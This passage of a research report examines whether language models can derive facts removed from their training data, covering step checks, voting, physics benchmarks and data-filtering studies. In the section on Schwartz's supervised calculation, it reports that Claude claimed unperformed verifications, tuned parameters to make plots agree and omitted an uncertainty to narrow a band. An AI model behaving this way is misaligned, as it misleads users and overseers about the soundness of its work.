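Shared errors are more harmful, because they can make one wrong answer more common than the correct one. Suppose half of a model's attempts at the radiation law start from the false pressure of 2u/3 and so arrive at T to the power 2.5, while 30% correctly give T⁴. Voting will tend to select the wrong law, and more attempts will make this more likely.

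Asking several copies of a model to debate does not solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how agents can check one another, excludes general debate from its main results because the messages can be persuasive and "sometimes confidently wrong". Using different models should help more, since they are less likely to share a false belief.

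### Checking every step

A step check accepts or rejects a single step, so the model can correct a mistake before building on it. This greatly reduces the computation needed for long derivations.

With only a final check, a model needs 1/pⁿ attempts on average. At p = 0.8 and n = 50, that is about 70,000 attempts, or 3.5 million steps. With a perfect step check, the model repeats each step until it passes. Each step takes 1/p tries on average, so the whole derivation takes n/p step attempts, or about 63. Doubling the length to 100 steps raises the average to 125 step attempts with step checks, and to almost five billion complete attempts with only a final check.

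Even occasional checks save a lot of work. With a check after every ten steps, the same 50-step derivation takes about 470 step attempts on average. When judging a filter, it therefore helps to ask whether a derivation has recognisable intermediate results, such as a quantity listed in a standard table.

Even an imperfect check on each step can make a long derivation much more likely to succeed. A model with p = 0.8 gets 50 steps in a row right about once in 70,000 attempts. Suppose a check accepts every correct step and rejects 95% of wrong ones, and the model retries each rejected step until one passes. The chance that all 50 accepted steps are correct is then 54%. If the check rejects 99% of wrong steps, the chance is 88%. The wrong steps that pass are silent errors, which still compound, but at a much lower rate.

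These calculations assume that each new attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. If the model always gets a step wrong, a perfect check will reject every attempt and the derivation will stop there. The user at least learns which step failed and can try another model or look for a missing premise.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that corrects errors at each step. MAKER made no mistakes in solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, a simple task that takes 1,048,575 moves.

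Each move went to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the history. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

Short, separate calls have an advantage even without voting. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, fitted accuracy on repetitive tasks with the curve

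exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹),

where N is the length, β₀ the basic error rate and α the factor by which the error rate grows with each additional item. If β₀ is 0.0001 and α is 1.05, a model completes 100 items in one response 29% of the time. Splitting the task into five responses of 20 items raises this to about 97%, ignoring any mistakes in putting the parts together. If α were 1, splitting would make no difference.

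But splitting alone could not get MAKER through a million moves. GPT-4.1 mini made a mistake on 0.22% of moves, which implies a horizon of about 315. Meyerson and colleagues had no outside check on the moves, so they used voting. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer led every other by v votes. If all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

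1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵛ).

At this error rate, a two-vote lead would give less than a 1% chance of completing all the moves correctly, while a three-vote lead gives about 99%. A four-vote lead would be enough for a billion moves. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total cost grows as s × ln(s).

Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the run would cost about $3,500. They projected $9,400 for o3-mini, a reasoning model with a slightly lower error rate, because its tokens cost more. So when voting is available, a cheap model with a moderate error rate can be a better choice than a more accurate one.

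The system also discarded responses that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Error rates rose from about one in 1,000 for short responses to about one in ten for those over roughly 700 tokens. Discarding these responses hardly changed the average error rate, because they were rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Several conditions made this result possible:

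- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to solve the puzzle.
- A short description of the disks contained everything that the next call needed to know.
- The right move was more likely than any wrong one at every step.
- Mistakes rarely recurred. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, with about 22 mistakes expected in each, the model made no mistake on the same move twice.

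Even in this run, one move needed 18 votes because the model repeatedly read a stack of disks from the wrong end. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company lab behind the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The result is strong evidence that length alone doesn't put a task out of reach, but a model deriving a missing fact has no known plan to follow. In a preliminary test, a version of the system that divided up problems itself multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95% of the time. However, dividing up a multiplication is much easier than planning an unfamiliar scientific derivation.

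### When every vote repeats the same mistake

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on a puzzle with harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, the player slides and jumps pieces along a line to swap two blocks of n pieces, each block a different colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 pieces of each colour.

They again supplied the strategy and used a separate call for each move. On most moves the models almost never made mistakes, but on a few the error rate exceeded 50%. This happened with o4-mini from n = 12 and with GPT-5.2 at n = 15. On these moves, extra votes mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

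Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. Under the voting formula, if the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote and its only rival has 60%, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% of the time when it is ten.

Separate calls can also make a mistake harder to repair, because each call takes the current position as given and the model cannot look back and notice an earlier slip. Even if every call starts from a fresh prompt, a wrong result still affects the calls that use it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which studies AI agents that work out sales taxes, notes that one wrong classification can bias later decisions about rates and exemptions. Overall accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than the product of the step rates.

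Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, samples the model's next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model plays out eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, which can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction. LEAD then chooses the next move by a vote among these longer sequences. With this method, o4-mini could solve puzzles up to n = 13, whereas separate calls failed beyond n = 11. However, LEAD still accepts a mistake that the model makes every time, because all the answers agree.

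The difficult moves differed substantially between models, so a vote among several models could succeed where one model always fails. A developer who tests only one model may therefore overestimate how well a filter works. However, models with the same gap in their training data may share the resulting false belief.

### Judging a step only on sound premises

A common way to check the steps of an ordinary scientific argument is to ask a language model whether each one follows from the text before it. This check can fail after the first mistake, because a later step may follow from a wrong one.

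ARES, a method by You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, addresses this by leaving unsupported steps out of the evidence for later ones. It works as follows:

1. Start with the premises, which the method normally takes as true.
2. Ask a language model how likely it is that the next step follows from the statements kept so far.
3. Keep the step with that probability. A step that scores 0.8 stays in the evidence on 80% of runs.
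4. Continue to the end of the derivation, then repeat the whole process many times.
5. Average each step's scores over all the runs. A low average suggests a mistake.

For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to estimate every average to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. That guarantee covers only the accuracy of the averages. If the judging language model is wrong about whether a claim follows from others, ARES's estimates will include those errors, however precise they are.

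You et al. tested ARES on artificial chains from which they removed a rule that a later step needed. They scored methods by macro-F1, which penalizes both missed mistakes and false alarms. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, ARES scored at least 89% on chains of up to 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

ARES's advantage nearly disappeared on more natural reasoning. On the long solutions that He and colleagues collected, ARES scored 70.8%, against 69.9% for judging each step on all the text before it. On another set of mathematical solutions, it scored 64.0%, against 64.3% for a model that judged the whole solution at once. You and colleagues explain that these solutions contain fewer carried-over mistakes and the human labels do not always mark them. The artificial tests show that ARES handles carried-over mistakes well, but it does little to help a judge that cannot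 recognise the original mistake.

ARES also cannot detect a false premise that it takes as true. If a derivation starts from an incorrect radiation pressure of 2u/3, every later step can still earn a high score.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Checking whether each step is correct does not determine which steps to take. Someone deriving the radiation law could correctly differentiate the energy relation in many ways that bring them no closer to u = aT⁴, and each step would pass the check.

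If a derivation has n steps with b plausible moves at each, no two routes meet, and only one reaches the target, a search may have to consider up to bⁿ routes. A final check can confirm the right route but doesn't help find it. With three moves at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion routes.

This is the worst case. A model that picks the useful move 70% of the time would need only about 1,250 attempts on average to get 20 choices in a row right. Real derivations also have several routes to the same result, and many steps leave no real choice. A recognisable intermediate result every five steps would also cut the search to at most 4 × 3⁵ = 972 short routes.

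People often narrow a search by working backwards from the result as well as forwards from the premises. That is difficult when the result is unknown, although its form may be clear from the question. For example, if a model is asked how radiant energy (u) depends on temperature (T), it needs to find an equation containing only u and T.

Choosing a route well therefore matters as much as carrying it out. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, measured this ability using records of AI agents working on software engineering and machine-learning research. They looked for points where two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded, or where an agent abandoned one direction and later succeeded with another. They then showed a model the work up to that point and asked it to choose between the two directions.

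They made 502 such questions and asked each one twice, with the options in both orders. An answer counted only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. The models averaged 62.3% when the work so far contained a decisive fact, and 21.0% when the decisive evidence appeared only after substantial further work.

More reasoning barely improved scores. Going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. The models reasoned longest on the questions they got wrong most often. Self-correction can repair a faulty step, but these results suggest that thinking longer doesn't reveal which of two reasonable routes will succeed.

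This test doesn't show that models cannot find long derivations. Its questions came from engineering and machine learning, and some may have had no answer that anyone could work out at the time. It also didn't let models try both directions, as someone with many attempts could. Training seems to improve these choices. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that had seen how each choice turned out, and the trained model chose better on unseen tasks and completed more software tasks.

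To estimate p, graders should do more than mark each line as valid or invalid. A model that writes 50 valid lines without reaching the result has failed, but a p based on validity alone would be 100%.

### The checks that science offers

Checking that both sides of an equation have the same units is quick and works on every line, but it misses wrong numerical factors. The escape velocity of Mars is √(2GM/R), where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R its radius. Leaving out the 2 gives about 3.6 kilometres per second instead of 5.0, with the same units. The check also depends on what the model knows about the constants in an equation. For example, the false law that thermal radiation at temperature T has energy density aT^2.5 passes if a is an unknown constant, because a can have whatever units the equation needs. The law fails if the only constants available are Boltzmann's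 constant k, the speed of light c and Planck's constant h, because these can form an energy density only with T⁴.

**Limiting cases.** A general formula should agree with a simpler one under the conditions where the simpler one holds. Einstein's formula for kinetic energy, for example, becomes ½mv² at low speeds. This check often detects wrong factors, but it misses any mistake that vanishes in the limit. The next term in Einstein's formula is ⅜mv⁴/c², and a model that wrote ⅝ instead would still pass. The person or model doing the check must also know the simpler formula, which a filter may have removed.

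A simulation of a projectile launched from the surface of Mars at 3.6 kilometres per second would show it falling back. This would expose the missing factor of 2 without anyone repeating the derivation. But the simulation won't reveal an error in an assumption it shares with the derivation, such as the wrong mass for Mars.

**Formal proof.** A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from stated rules, and some recent models can write proofs in this form. It is the most reliable step check, because it can reject every invalid inference in a proof of any length. It does not test whether the premises describe the real world. For example, a proof that a pressure of 2u/3 leads to T to the power 2.5 is valid even if that pressure is wrong for the system being studied. The formal statement may also differ from the intended question.

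An experiment can reveal a false premise that passes every other check. Doubling an oven's temperature multiplies its radiant energy by 16 under the true law and by 5.7 under the false one, so even a rough measurement would distinguish them. An experiment usually doesn't show which step went wrong, and it can't separate answers that differ by less than the measurement error. It is also often the slowest and most expensive check, and a model without a laboratory needs a person to do it.

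Running a simple check first can make expensive experiments practical by reducing the number of candidates to test. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and a units check rejects 90% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. About 109 candidates remain for experiments, roughly a ninth of the original number. A second check that also rejects 90% of wrong answers would leave about 20 if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, but it would remove none if both checks missed the same mistakes.

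Someone judging a filter should therefore consider both how many attempts a likely user can make and what checks they can run. If two facts are at the same depth, one that a person can confirm with a cheap measurement is much easier to recover than one that only a major experiment can test.

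## How language models fare in real scientific derivations

In a real derivation, a model has to choose the steps, carry them out, catch its own mistakes and often decide what to check. The best models of 2026 usually succeed at well-posed physics calculations that would take a specialist about a day. Their performance on longer, less well-defined work is harder to judge. Even on short problems, faulty grading hid for a while how good they had become.

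### Correct answers marked wrong

Three widely used sets of physics problems have answers that a computer can check. PHYBench has 500 problems, from school to olympiad level. Its grading program compares the model's formula with a reference formula and gives partial credit for a near match. PRISM-Physics has 1,401 problems and lets testers grade the steps of a solution as well as the final answer.

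CritPt is a harder benchmark of 71 challenges that physicists wrote from their own unpublished research. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, compare the difficulty to that of a warm-up project for a new graduate student. The answers, such as numbers with several decimal places or complicated formulas, are hard to guess. In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% of the challenges on average, or 12.6% when it could run code and search the web. By mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a published score of 32%, which suggested that models still failed at most derivations of this kind.

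In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the questions, reference answers and grading. They then repaired or removed the faulty questions and tested GPT-5.6 Sol again.

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics (final answers only) | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
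| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |

In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity, but the grading program gave the model no credit. Physicists reviewed 250 answers from four benchmarks that the original graders had rejected. Of these rejections, 12 were due to the model's mistakes, 143 to faulty questions or reference answers, and 95 to graders marking correct answers wrong.

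The two columns of scores cover different questions, so the differences between them are only approximate. When two reviewers looked at the same rejected answer, they disagreed about the cause 29% of the time, and a third reviewer decided. CritPt's official solutions are private, so the reviewers worked out their own reference answers and could use AI tools to do so. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on 56 CritPt challenges in their original wording, so repairs to the questions explain little of the rise. Ansari and colleagues also cite a separate correction of CritPt by Anthropic, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88%.

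Grading errors like these can badly distort an estimate of p. If every CritPt challenge had the same number of steps, a score of 32% would imply an error rate per step more than eight times as high as a score of 87.5% would. The horizon would look about eight times too short, and a filter would look much safer than it is.

Weaker models did much worse on the corrected challenges. Among models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 scored 67% and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 28%.

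### Mistakes that recur on every attempt

The audit also shows how often repeated attempts fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each of the 54 corrected CritPt challenges four times and failed on 12.5% of its attempts. If attempts had failed independently at that rate, all four would have failed on about one challenge in 4,000. All four actually failed on 3 of the 54, and these 3 account for 12 of the model's 27 failed attempts.

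Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions, from all six benchmarks, that the model answered correctly at most once in four attempts. One question asked for the sum of three numbers. Every time, the model found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals instead.

Another question involved a projectile that explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path, and in all four attempts the model used this fact to work out where the fragments would land. But the principle didn't apply to the landing places, because the fragments can land at different times and so their landing places don't give the centre of mass at any one moment.

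In a third case, the model accepted a claim that a material is a superconductor, overlooking that the question allowed a parameter value at which electrons cannot move between sites.

Majority voting would have selected the wrong answer in the first two cases, and rechecking the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. All three errors look like false beliefs rather than slips, although four attempts are too few to be sure. The errors occurred in models trained on the full scientific literature, so a model can have false beliefs even when no filter has removed facts from its training data.

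### Where solutions first go wrong

A final score does not show which step failed. Some benchmarks give partial credit. According to *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), FrontierScience and PRL-Bench use detailed grading criteria, and CritPt divides its challenges into smaller checkpoints. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) covers problems from advanced undergraduate to research level, but harder problems don't necessarily require longer derivations.

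Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PhysElite*, looked directly for the first mistake in each solution. They collected 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning students and gave them to 18 models. Newer models have since replaced most of the 18. Three language models served as judges, dividing each solution into its main steps and marking each step as correct, partly correct or wrong.

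Claude Opus 4.6 made its first mistake at step 2.5 on average, and GPT-4o at step 1.6. The solutions were short, so these averages don't mean that the models can manage only two or three correct steps. If mistakes were spread evenly over a five-step solution, their average position would be step 3.

Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers and found that nearly two-thirds came from mistakes in setting up the problem. The model misread the physical situation in 31%, misapplied a law in 25%, and misread the geometry or diagram in 8%. Algebra mistakes accounted for 18% and purely numerical mistakes for 6%. Most of the rest were incomplete solutions. A p measured on running sums therefore leaves out the most common causes of failure in these solutions.

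The best model in this test, Grok 4.2, answered only 33.7% of the problems correctly. Given the corrections to other benchmarks, a score this low is somewhat suspect, especially since most of the answers are formulas that can be written in several ways. However, Xu and colleagues had experts check a sample of 800 graded responses, and the students scored only 48.5%.

A solution can also reach the correct final answer despite a mistake. Grok 4.2 got the final answer right on 33.7% of problems, but the judges found every step fully correct on only 21.8%. This suggests that at least a third of its correct answers came with a flawed step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a grading method that avoids this problem. The judge sees a solution only up to one step, assumes that the earlier steps are right, and decides whether the current step contains the first mistake, which matches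 the definition of p. *LSR-Ben* (2026) also uses the position of the first wrong step, and includes exam-style problems in chemistry and biology.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer calculations. Experts contributed 50 research-level problems whose answers they had not published. Most require adapting a known method to a new case, and an expert in the exact subject could typically solve one in about a day or less.

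One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the paper, change its equations, write a program that solves them without failing at the end points, and read off the answer. One of the paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

Every model could write and run code. Each attempted the problems once with web search and once without.

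| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. In several cases Chandra and colleagues first thought the model was wrong, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions. Each model had only one run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. A score of 46 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 81% to 98%.

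The one problem that no model solved required working backwards from a curve to an equation that would produce it. Without web search, Astra declared two solvable problems impossible. Some of the weaker models' mistakes came from using a correct formula where it didn't apply. On the black-hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional equations without changing them. GLM also made an early sign error in a group of linked problems, and the error carried over to the others. This was the main reason GLM scored lower with web search than without it.

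Running code can greatly reduce the number of steps in a derivation. One of the problems involves simulating how a fluid flows over a flat plate. The arithmetic is too long to write out, but a model that can run code only has to set up the equations, choose a sensible grid and interpret the output. If the likely user can let the model run code, a developer should not assume a fact is out of reach just because the calculation is enormous.

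### A long calculation under supervision

The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, in *vibe physics* (2026), describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation that led to a published paper. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of debris produced when electrons collide with their antiparticles. The usual approximations fail near one value of the C-parameter, and Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there. He chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself.

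Schwartz first asked several leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed. He then had three models draft plans and merge them into a list of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote the result of each task to a separate file so it could look it up later. It went through the stages in about two and a half hours, leaving the numerical work for afterwards. The whole project took two weeks, compared with the year he says such a paper usually takes.

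The worst mistake came near the beginning, when Claude copied a formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The resulting formula was wrong, and all the later results depended on it. Schwartz missed the error at first, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude had not recognised that the formula needed to be derived again, but once Schwartz told it which part was wrong and to derive it from first principles, it corrected the formula and recalculated the results.

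Claude said it had verified results when it had not, and some of its verification documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It also adjusted parameters until the plots agreed, and left out one source of uncertainty because including it made the band look too wide. Anyone measuring the share of mistakes a model catches (d) should therefore count actual repairs rather than the model's claims to have checked its work.

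Outside checks worked better. Schwartz told Claude to apply standard tests, such as limiting cases. Each test took Claude about five minutes and revealed mistakes. He also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations. Agreement among all three models was a good sign, but in a few places they all missed the same terms.

To get all 102 dependent tasks right half the time, an unsupervised model could leave an uncorrected mistake in only about one task in 147. Claude Opus 4.5 clearly fell far short of that on this project. The comparison is rough, because the tasks included reviewing papers and writing documentation, and a single task could contain many inferences. Newer models probably need less help. But the first draft looked professional, and a user without Schwartz's knowledge would have struggled to see that it was wrong. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*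 describes a similar experience. The physicist, Shih, had Claude do the practical work of a research project, but had to supervise it carefully because it sometimes repeated errors.

A model can also guess a general result from simple cases, without a long derivation. Anthropic (2026) describes a calculation about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had worked out by hand the amplitudes, which determine how likely a collision is, for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions became unmanageable as the number grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, noticed a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A system built on GPT-5.2 then derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. The formula also agreed with a known recursion relation and theorem.

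Counting only the steps of a direct derivation would have overestimated how hard this formula was to find. If the simplest cases of a removed fact are easy to calculate and show a clear pattern, the model may be able to guess the rest, and then it only needs a way to confirm the guess.

### Hundreds of new results in mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

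Some results took much longer. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model worked on it for about 88 hours, and that formalisation and checking took another 17.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the other results might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites the website Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript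 and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae says outside experts found the sign error.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, and some of the revisions only clarified statements or corrected citations. This percentage is not an estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong, because about half of the results had not been fully verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors.

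Checking these derivations may take a long time. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Australian Computer Society, 2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A derivation that no expert can follow and no program has checked is of limited use, even if it is correct. With a removed fact, a user may therefore have the right answer and still be unable to rely on it.

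The release shows that current models can find proofs that mathematicians had looked for without success, and that many of these proofs pass a check of every step. It is weaker evidence of how often a model succeeds on a given problem. Even if each of the 722 manuscripts solved a different problem, they would cover only 18% of the 4,000 problems. Infobae reports that thousands of problems remained unsolved, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish those too.

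### Comparing the sciences

Mathematics has the best methods for checking the steps of a derivation. Steps are harder to check in other sciences, where derivations usually depend on approximations and on measured values, which mathematical derivations don't use.

| Field | Checks on a step | Checks on the result | Measured values and approximations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Proof checker, once someone has formalised the statement | A complete proof | None |
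| Theoretical physics | Units, limiting cases, algebra software | Simulation or experiment | Often a few constants and several approximations |
| Chemistry and biology | Units and arithmetic, but few checks on the assumptions | Usually an experiment | Usually many of both |

Models' results follow the same order, at least for mathematics and physics. Ansari and colleagues tried the kinds of AI system that had solved open problems in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics. The systems made much less progress and did not fully solve any of them. One explanation is that in mathematics a proof checker lets a system discard wrong steps immediately. Another, which Schwartz emphasises, is that physicists have to choose the right approximation without a formal rule for doing so. Chandra and colleagues add that good physicists replace a problem that is too hard with a simpler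 one that is still interesting, and that in their experience current systems seldom do this well. None of these studies shows how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

In chemistry, for example, a model can derive that dissolving salt in water lowers the freezing point in proportion to the number of dissolved particles. To calculate the size of the drop, it also needs the measured heat required to melt ice. For 58 grams of table salt in a kilogram of water, the simplest formula gives a drop of 3.7 degrees Celsius, but the measured drop is about 3.4. The formula assumes that the dissolved particles don't affect one another, which is nearly true in very dilute solutions but less accurate here. The algebra doesn't show at what concentration this assumption becomes too inaccurate to use.

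The problem can be worse in biology, where each step of a derivation can look sensible even though the conclusion is wrong. Animals lose heat through their skin, so a model might reason that an animal's energy use should grow with its surface area, and therefore with its mass to the power 2/3. An elephant weighs about 200,000 times as much as a mouse, so by this argument it should use about 3,400 times as much energy. But the biologist Max Kleiber found from measurements in 1932 that the power was close to 3/4, which gives a factor of about 9,500. Biologists still argue about the reason. It takes data on real animals to show that the surface-area estimate may be too low by a factor of almost three.

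An estimate for chemistry or biology should include these uncertainties. If a derivation relies on five approximations and each has a 90% chance of being good enough, all five hold only 59% of the time, even if the model makes no other mistakes. If the graders who measured p counted a bad approximation as a wrong step, p already includes this risk, and multiplying by 59% would count it twice.

Very little direct evidence exists on long derivations in chemistry or biology. *LSR-Ben* tests whether models can find the first mistake in an exam-style solution, which is a much shorter task. A model that solves 92% of specialist physics problems may not do as well on long derivations in these fields. Relying on it to fail would also be risky, since some removed facts may follow from general principles in a few steps.

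### How much of this was derivation?

The studies above measure success per problem, which is difficult to convert into a horizon. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92% of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*. The model's horizon would be about 250 steps if a typical problem took 30 steps, but only about 83 if it took 10. Chandra and colleagues did not count the steps, so their results are better evidence about the kind of work a model can do than about how many inferences it can make in a row.

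The choice of problems matters too. *TheoPhysEval* contains questions with known answers, and Schwartz chose a problem that he expected to be solvable. A fact filtered out of the text has also been discovered already, but if it was discovered in a laboratory, it may not be derivable from the remaining text.

Recall is a larger problem. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who owns the website that listed the problems as open, used "open" to mean only that he did not know of a solution.

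A model can't recall an answer that was never published, but it may still recall parts of the derivation. Many of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* require detailed formulas from the literature, and one uses notation that a person could not understand without reading a particular paper. Yet the models did almost as well without web search as with it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

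Suppose a model solves 92% of 60-step problems, reliably recalling 40 of the steps and working out the other 20. If a filter removed the texts behind those 40 steps from its training data, the model would have to work out all 60. At the same error rate per step, its success rate would fall to 0.92³, or about 78%. It would fall further if the steps it used to recall were harder than the others, or if gaps in its knowledge led to false beliefs. To measure this effect, researchers need models trained without those texts.

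## What models trained without the facts can work out

Researchers have trained two kinds of model without such texts. Filtered models have the texts removed from their training data, and vintage models are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Tests of these models have not yet shown how long a derivation a model can complete to recover a missing fact, because the tests of filtered models asked for quick answers and the vintage models are too weak to reason at length. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who trained ordinary models to forget an algorithm and then asked them to reinvent it.

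### Filtered models and quick answers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents on an area of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Their strictest filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents. On four-option questions used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, a model trained on the unfiltered data scored about 50%, while the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject.

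The models answered single questions without long reasoning, and the researchers had not trained them to hold a conversation or work through a problem in writing. As the running-sum tests showed, models that can't write out their reasoning fail after a few dependent steps. A score no better than chance on quick questions therefore shows that a model can't recall the answer or infer it in a step or two. If the answer were ten steps away, the model would score at chance even if a reasoning model could derive it.

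In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. The filter had removed facts but not the models' ability to understand them, so a model that managed to derive one intermediate result could probably then use it.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Filtering lowered a model's score on four-option questions about weapons-related subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the points above the 25% expected from chance. If the model guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 12% of the questions before filtering and 8% after. Filtering therefore had little knowledge to remove, and this model too had to choose an answer without long reasoning.

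Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, in models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size.

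This growth is some evidence against the idea that larger models work out missing facts by themselves. If they had been working out medicine from the biology they read, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have narrowed as the models grew. But 1.8 billion parameters is very small by current standards, and predicting a medical article depends heavily on names and phrasing that no derivation would supply. The largest filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams, and their free answers to ordinary health questions were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, but these tests didn't involve long reasoning either. The factor of 7,000 therefore measures how much a model failed to learn from its training text, not how much harder it is to derive a medical fact.

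### Does filtering work well enough?

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained publicly why the company had decided not to rely on filtering training data to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that a model without the knowledge cannot help even if someone steals it or tricks it into ignoring its rules. But Anthropic had found that filtering out only very specific information had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Filtering more would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models increasingly use tools to do their own research.

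The argument is strongest as a claim about premises. Dangerous knowledge rests largely on ordinary science. A developer can remove the conclusions with little harm to the model's other abilities, but removing the premises makes it worse at legitimate work, and the better a model gets at reasoning from the premises, the less it matters that the conclusions were removed. The point about tools is also well supported, since the models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information they found in the prompt. However, a search engine may supply the missing fact directly, so a filter that fails in this way is not evidence about whether the model could have derived the fact.

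Wei gave no figures. A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, which had prevented most of the damage to general biology knowledge in the co-author's project. The co-author also asked whether the tests resembled textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had really run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

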